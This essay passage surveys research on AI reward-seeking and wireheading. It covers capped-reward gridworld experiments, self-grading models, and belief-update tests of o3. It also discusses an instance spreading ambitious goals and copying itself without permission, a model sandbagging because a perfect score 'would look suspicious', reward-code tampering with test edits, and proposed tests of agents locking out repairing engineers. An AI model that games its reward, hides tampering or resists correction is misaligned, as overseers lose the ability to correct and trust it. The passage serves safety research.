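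An AI can also become ambitious in more mundane ways. An instance with a very ambitious task may decide that completing it requires a lot of influence. An instance that hides a mistake may have to hide the cover-up as well, and each further lie gives it more to lose if people find out. An instance may also start running copies of itself on its company's computers without permission, perhaps only to explore without supervision. It then has a reason to keep its developers from ever discovering and correcting this, and the copies can plan how to do that unobserved.

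Such a change could be extremely rare and still matter. If one instance in a million develops an ambitious long-term goal, a company that runs ten million instances will almost certainly have some that do. Instances may share notes, memory files and code, so the goal could spread. As an example of an odd trait spreading from one output to the next, Mallen cites Grok, a chatbot that for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X.

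Ambitious goals would also be more likely to spread. An instance with a long-term plan can benefit from giving other instances the same goal, while an instance whose only goal is a high score today gains nothing from doing so. An ambitious goal may therefore become dominant over time, even if very few instances have it at first.

Mallen describes this analysis as speculative. It also depends on instances being able to influence each other's goals, so developers could reduce the danger by limiting what instances can share and by checking for changes in their behaviour throughout deployment. Continuing to train the AI on its real work might also help, because its actions would still have to earn a high reward and its goal would still make sense. But if that training rewarded the success of the whole deployment, the AI might come to see the deployment as a single task. Its instances would then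 share a goal and have much less reason to report one another.

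## What experiments and observations show

The arguments about protecting a modest goal mostly concern hypothetical agents, but a few researchers have tested working systems by giving them a capped reward or control over their own reward.

### A capped reward with a reset button

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether capping a learning agent's reward stops it from exploiting that reward. The agents moved around small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The agent earned close to 1 point for finishing quickly and less for finishing slowly.

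The agent also received a reward modelled on hunger. It had three "needs": to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need was a number between 0 and 1 that started at 0.5, grew a little at every step, and fell when the agent satisfied it. Metoyer squared the three numbers and added them up to get the agent's "drive", which therefore started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step, the agent's reward was the amount its drive had fallen, which was negative if the drive had risen.

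This caps the total reward. If the drive goes from D₀ to D₁ to D₂, the rewards are (D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + …, which add up to the starting drive minus the final one. The drive can't fall below 0, so no agent can collect more than 0.75 from its needs in one episode. Picking up the key repeatedly doesn't raise the total, because each time the need grows back, the agent loses the reward it got for relieving it. The cap also holds when the agent discounts future reward.

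Metoyer then turned an action that normally did nothing into a reset button that set all three needs to 0. Pressing it at the start of an episode gave the agent the full reward of 0.75 at once. The agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 2 million steps per run.

The button reduced the number of runs that learned to solve DoorKey from 71 of 80 to 2 of 80 with the same random seeds. In KeyCorridor, it reduced the number from 20 of 20 to 0 of 20.

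The agents' reward did not favour giving up on the task, even though the result looks like a small-scale version of Bach's joke. An agent that doesn't solve the task can get at most 0.75 in an episode. Solving it adds nearly a full point to whatever the agent gets from its needs. In a typical DoorKey layout, the shortest solution takes 17 steps and earns a task reward of about 0.98. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each world and found that on every one, an agent could get a discounted total of at least 1.46 by using the button and then solving the task.

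So the best policy tampers and still does its job. It presses the button at the start, collects a reward of 0.75 and heads for the goal. Whether a second press just before the goal is worthwhile depends on how fast the needs grow. If nothing else relieves them and they grow by 1/160 per step, they reach about 0.11 each 17 steps after a press, for a drive of only 0.03. If they grow by 1/40 per step, they reach about 0.43 each, for a drive of 0.54, so pressing again recovers a useful amount. Two presses beat one at the faster rate on all 200 DoorKey layouts Metoyer checked, while one press was best at the slower rate on 143 of them.

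When Metoyer replayed the trained agents on the 200 DoorKey layouts, they earned a discounted total of about 0.7, less than half of what was available. Their choices were close to random. At the slower growth rate, they pressed the button on only 6% to 10% of steps, while choosing at random among the seven actions would give 14%. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only about one episode in six. Metoyer concludes that the algorithm failed to learn the task, which is a safer conclusion than that it learned to tamper.

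Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent that acts at random presses the button about 91 times in a full-length episode, so its needs stay close to 0 and it collects most of the 0.75 without having learned anything. It reaches the goal only occasionally, and the reward for doing so has to compete with frequent small rewards from the button. The training logs fit this account. Of 77 runs that came across the goal early and later failed, only 7 had partly learned to reach it before they declined.

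These agents failed to learn; they weren't following a plan to enjoy their reward undisturbed. A planner with the same reward would have pressed the button once or twice and then solved the task. Nobody tried to remove the button or repair the needs, so even an excellent planner would have had no need to defend its reward. The experiments by Majha and colleagues with the wireheading tile also included no threat to the reward.

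The experiment demonstrates fairly well the safety valve from the 2019 Alignment Forum post, in which a system that finds easy reward early on stops getting better at anything else. It also shows how easily a developer can disable it. Metoyer subtracted a small penalty from the reward for every press and trained 20 agents at each penalty size in DoorKey, at the slower growth rate.

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task | Share of steps spent pressing | Typical episode length |
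|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps |

A cost of 0.1 was enough because tampering was worth so little to begin with. In a smaller version of the grid, Metoyer calculated that the best policy gains only about 0.01 by using the button, and stops using it once a press costs more than 0.0114. Metoyer had predicted, before running the experiment, that the agents would go on pressing at a cost of 0.1 and that only 3 of 20 would solve the task. (Metoyer registered predictions for most of the project in this way, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed.)

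The penalty works like an effort penalty applied to a single action. It worked because Metoyer knew which action was tampering and could penalize it every time. A developer who doesn't know how a system might tamper can't set a penalty for it.

Another set of agents scored poorly on their own reward without any button. When the needs grew quickly, many DoorKey agents repeatedly picked up the key, because each successful pick-up relieved one need. This happened in 18 of 20 runs at a growth rate of 1/30 per step. Nine such agents that Metoyer examined from a still faster setting averaged a reward of −0.94 per episode, because the other two needs kept growing while they handled the key. In KeyCorridor, the habit appeared early in training and then disappeared.

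Arguments about incentives apply to agents that are good at getting what they are rewarded for, and these agents weren't. The cap removed their incentive to abandon the task, but they abandoned it anyway.

Language models can also fail to keep to bounded goals. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and colleagues, 2025) had language models run a simple process over many steps, for instance by keeping a quantity near a target or balancing several quantities against one another. The models often did this sensibly for a long stretch, then began ignoring the target or pushing one quantity ever higher while neglecting the rest.

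The models received these goals as written instructions, so the result shows how well they follow a bounded goal over time but gives little evidence of what they want. A model that sees a long list of its own past actions may simply start copying the pattern. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make an AI modest by telling it to aim for a moderate amount.

### Models that grade themselves

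Tampering was even easier in Africa and Ting's experiment, because the model only had to write down a high number. They trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

One experiment compared three arrangements. In the first, the model did the task and an outside measure set its reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third, the model's grade was its reward. Language models tend to be overconfident even when their grades don't affect their reward, so the second arrangement provides a baseline. Any extra grade inflation in the third has to come from the model's control over its reward.

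The effect was largest for summaries. When Llama's own grade set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while the quality of its summaries, measured by overlap with reference summaries, was about 0.05. With outside grading, quality was about 0.20. Llama's self-grades exceeded true quality by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it. So control over the reward added roughly 0.37, and ordinary overconfidence accounts for the rest. On film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the inflation was only about 0.20.

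Systems that wireheaded didn't always stop doing their tasks. Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable enough model may add the reward from tampering to the reward from honest work. The best policy in Metoyer's grids also does this. This is evidence against the idea that a system with easy access to its reward will always become useless.

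But these results are weak evidence that either model wanted reward. The training algorithm strengthens whatever the model wrote before a high reward. If the reward is the grade, high grades precede high rewards, so the algorithm makes high grades more common. This would happen even if the model had no idea that it was being rewarded. Africa and Ting also tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, gave them no way to keep control of the grade, and never threatened to take that control away.

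### Whether current models want reward

Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that training a system with reward need not make it want reward. In most reinforcement learning, reward is a number the training algorithm uses to adjust the system's parameters, so that whatever computation led to a rewarded action becomes more likely to happen again. The system never receives this number in the way a person receives money. If a robot is rewarded for picking up litter, training strengthens something like "when there is litter nearby, go and get it", but it need not produce the thought "litter brings reward, and I want reward".

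Turner also argued that such training is unlikely to reinforce tampering. The robot practices picking up litter but doesn't practice editing its own reward, unless it happens to try that during training. A system that later becomes clever enough to understand that it could edit its reward might well choose not to, for the same reason as Omohundro's chess machine.

This argument doesn't rule out trained systems that aim at reward, so researchers have to test for them. Testing is difficult because a model whose goal is a high score will behave the same as a model whose goal is to help, as long as helping earns the score.

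Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its work, and checking whether its behaviour changed too. To change the belief, they trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as company memos, news articles and academic papers, that described a world in which the grader had certain preferences. They didn't just state the preferences in a prompt because a capable model might not believe it, or might spot the test.

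Højmark and colleagues' first attempts failed. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, and then taught it that European law preferred a certain style of code. The model adopted the style because it concluded that OpenAI's leadership must support European law. So the researchers put two authorities in conflict. They teach one copy of a model that the grader likes one style and users like the opposite, and teach a second copy the reverse. If both copies use the style the grader likes, they can't be doing it to please the users. In tests on models deliberately trained to please a particular authority, this method identified the right one.

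Researchers applied the method to snapshots of o3, an OpenAI model, taken from a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
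|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late snapshot's 87% was close to its rate before it had read any of the documents, so believing that the grader wanted the task done changed little. It became honest when it believed that the grader wanted honesty. On coding style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the snapshots also sided increasingly with the grader as training went on, while their preferences between users, leadership and European law hardly changed.

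Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

That is good evidence that some models' behaviour depends on what they think will score well, and it counts against reading Turner's argument as a claim that reward-seeking doesn't happen. But it covers only coding tasks, and the o3 snapshots were not the model that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some quirk of the documents favoured the grader. They suspect, for example, that having so many documents about promises made honesty more salient to the model, regardless of which authority favoured it.

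More importantly for the question of self-limiting defects, the measure doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants approval to protect some other aim, since both would break the promise 87% of the time. Guaranteed reward might satisfy the first model, but the second would stop caring about the grader as soon as the grader had no power over it. The test also doesn't measure how far ahead the model looks, which strongly affects whether it would protect its reward.

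The size of the effect seems to depend a great deal on the model and the setting. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its training on automatically scored tasks, and didn't find the effect. This was one person's work during a training course, and Olmo's training differs from o3's, so the two results can both be right.

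Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment by Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, ones that invited cheating. The model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated readily on graded work. When a user asked for help with a terrorist plot or urged it to escape to the internet, it usually behaved as well as the ordinary model, but it could be talked into both if the researchers said they would grade its answer and put a grader in plain view. Such a model seems to aim for a good grade when one is available and otherwise to have ordinary values. We can't predict from the Lebowski argument, or from the reply to it, what it would do if it gained control of its grader.

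Low rates of cheating don't show that a model is indifferent to its score either. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a test by the security startup Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited flaws in the scoring 0.8% of the time over 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so 4.1% of the time. Several other companies' models had rates above 10%. A model with no interest in its score would do well on this test, but so would one that cares about its score and has worked out that its graders now punish cheating.

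### Why training might produce reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase, because working out what the grader will reward helps on almost any task. Some researchers have recently tried to formalize this argument mathematically.

Suppose half of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and these answers succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. Suppose each round of training makes answers more or less common in proportion to their reward. After one round, the share of answers with grader reasoning rises from 50% to 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.55, or about 54.5%. After ten rounds it is about 86%. The reasoning spreads because answers that contain it succeed more often, even though no one rewards the reasoning itself.

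Biologists describe this kind of change with the Price equation. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average success. In the example, the covariance is 0.025 and the average success is 0.55, which gives the same rise of 4.5 points. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning, starting with a toy system of 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depends on a hidden quality of the action, and a separate trait is correlated with that quality but does not affect the reward. Positively correlated traits became more common during training, and negatively correlated ones became rarer. The paper then applies the equation to small language models.

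*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) addresses the same problem with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework breaks the change in a trait into the separate training pressures that cause it, so that researchers can measure each one. One of its predictions is that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

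Suppose a developer runs 10,000 practice attempts. If they all come from one environment, a trick specific to that environment can earn reward 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, each such trick can earn reward only ten times, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can still earn reward on all 10,000 attempts.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. It adds that, in the model, reward-seeking reasoning takes over with enough variety, however rare it is at first. When its starting probability and the amount of variety are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between where it takes over and where it doesn't is close to a straight line.

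The weak point in this argument is the step from a toy model to a real one. A real model could learn to work out what the grader will reward, but it could also learn the equally general habit of working out what the user wants. Where the grader scores answers by how well they serve the user, both habits get the same reward and the mathematics doesn't favour either. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the grader can be fooled or rewards something else. The prediction therefore depends partly on the quality of the graders, which a developer can improve.

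### Signs that a model guards its score

A few observations come closer to a system defending its reward. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos records a case in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It gave up a little of its score to lower the risk of losing all of it, as the argument about protecting reward predicts.

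In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a Claude model on a series of tasks that it could cheat on, first through flattery and later in more serious ways. They then let it work in a folder that contained the code for its own reward. In 45 of 32,768 attempts, the model rewrote that code to increase its reward, and in 7 of those 45 it also altered the tests that would have exposed the change.

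Seven cases in more than 32,000 attempts is a very low rate, and the model had been through a curriculum designed to encourage this behavior. The cases are still real examples of a system tampering with its reward and then making the tampering harder to discover. But in both studies, the concealment took almost no effort and ended within a single task. Neither model stopped a person from repairing anything or had to weigh months of future reward against the risk of conflict.

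### Rats and people with electrodes

The word "wireheading" comes from brain-stimulation experiments that people often treat as a preview of what a wireheading AI would do. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. With an electrode in the right place, a rat would press hundreds of times an hour. In later work by Olds, some rats kept pressing for about a day without a break, slept, and started again. Rats also crossed an electrified floor to reach the lever, and put up with stronger shocks for it than hungry rats did for food.

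Olds and Milner did not report rats pressing the lever until they died, but that popular story has some basis in a 1965 study by Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy. Their rats could get food for only an hour a day, and during that hour had to choose between a lever for food and a lever for stimulation. Some chose stimulation so often that they starved. But when Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer (1964) gave rats food and stimulation around the clock, the rats stimulated themselves for weeks and still ate and slept. So rats will press the lever at the expense of a vital need when they have to choose quickly, but mostly don't when they have time for both.

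*Compulsive Thalamic Self-Stimulation* (Portenoy and colleagues, 1986) describes the best-known human case, a woman with chronic pain who could control the current to an electrode in her thalamus, a region deep in the brain. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations. At her worst she used the device all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged her family to limit her access, then soon demanded it back.

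These cases give some support to both sides of the argument about AI. The neglect fits the harmless-defect view, since the woman and the rats mainly harmed themselves. The electrified floor and the demands for the device fit the reply, since they show that a creature with direct access to reward will put up with pain or conflict to keep it. However, neither the rats nor the woman planned very far ahead to secure the supply. Rats don't know that a scientist controls the current, and they soon stop pressing when it goes off. The woman knew who could take the device away, but part of her wanted them to do it.

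The analogy to AI fails in several ways. Animals have other drives that compete with pressing the lever, and an AI might have none. Animals also tire and starve, which limits how long they can neglect everything else, and software has no such limit. The most important difference, which Turner pointed out, is that an electrode acts on an animal that already has a system for wanting things, and the current itself creates the urge for more. The reward in machine learning is usually a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust parameters. After training, a language model with fixed parameters typically receives no reward at all, so it would have a supply of reward to guard only if it had come to care about something like a score.

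### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested a capable planner that could tamper with its reward, knew that somebody would come to repair it, and had the means to stop them. A simple version of this experiment could be run in a grid world.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.3 per step for honest work and 1 per step if it tampers with its reward. An engineer will arrive at a known time, restore the original reward and permanently prevent tampering. The agent can lock the engineer out, but this takes five steps, during which it receives no reward. If γ is the discount factor and the agent does this just before the engineer arrives, it loses (1 − γ⁵)/(1 − γ) and gains 0.7γ⁵/(1 − γ). The gain exceeds the loss when γ is above about 0.90. With a discount factor of 0.95, the agent would give up 4.5 to gain 10.8, so it should lock the engineer out. With a discount factor of 0.8,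 it would give up 3.4 to gain 1.1, so it should let the engineer in.

An agent that searches through an accurate model of the grid will follow this arithmetic almost by definition, so running it would mainly check that the set-up works. It would be more interesting to test a trained agent whose discount factor, if it has anything like one, was not chosen by anyone. Given Metoyer's results, researchers would first have to show that the agent can plan well enough to score well by its own reward. Otherwise, a failure to lock the door might only reflect poor planning.

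The experimenters would also have to avoid training the agent to lock engineers out. If it practises doing so and gets more reward each time, it will learn to do it by habit, just as Llama learned to write high grades. Instead, the agent should learn in one set of grids that it can tamper with its reward, in another that engineers undo tampering, and in a third that locked doors keep people out. It should face all three conditions together only in the test. If it then locks the door on its first attempt, it has probably worked out that this will stop engineers from undoing its tampering.

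Two additions would directly test the disputed claims about modest goals. The first is to give the agent a choice of defences, each with a different penalty and chance of failure. It could move its reward device to an empty room, offer the engineer something in exchange for leaving it alone, or permanently disable the engineer. Its choices would show how much power it takes when less would be enough. The second is to add a comparison agent that can't tamper with its reward and faces an engineer who will stop the reward it earns honestly. If this agent locks the door just as often, the danger doesn't depend on wireheading.

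The same experiment could be run on a language model acting as a coding agent in a sealed test environment. The agent would have a long job and could edit the script that scores its work. A note among its files would mention that a maintenance program restores the script every night, and the agent would have permission to cancel that program. Models might cancel it for many reasons, including carelessness, so the method of Højmark and colleagues would help identify the motive. One copy of the model would learn from invented documents that restoring the script lowers the scores of agents that have edited it, and another would learn that it leaves their scores unchanged. If the first copy cancelled the program much more often, that would be evidence that it was protecting its score.

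Researchers could then vary how long the score matters. If it counts only until the evening, a repair at midnight doesn't threaten it, and Mallen's account of reward-seekers implies that a model that cares only about its current task should ignore the repair. If the score counts for months, a repair on any night threatens the same model's score.

A negative result would be hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise a test of reward-seeking and pick the answer they think the evaluators want. A model might also leave the repair program alone because it expects people to catch it. Researchers could lower that expectation by making the cancellation look safer, but that might make a suspicious model more likely to take it for a trap.
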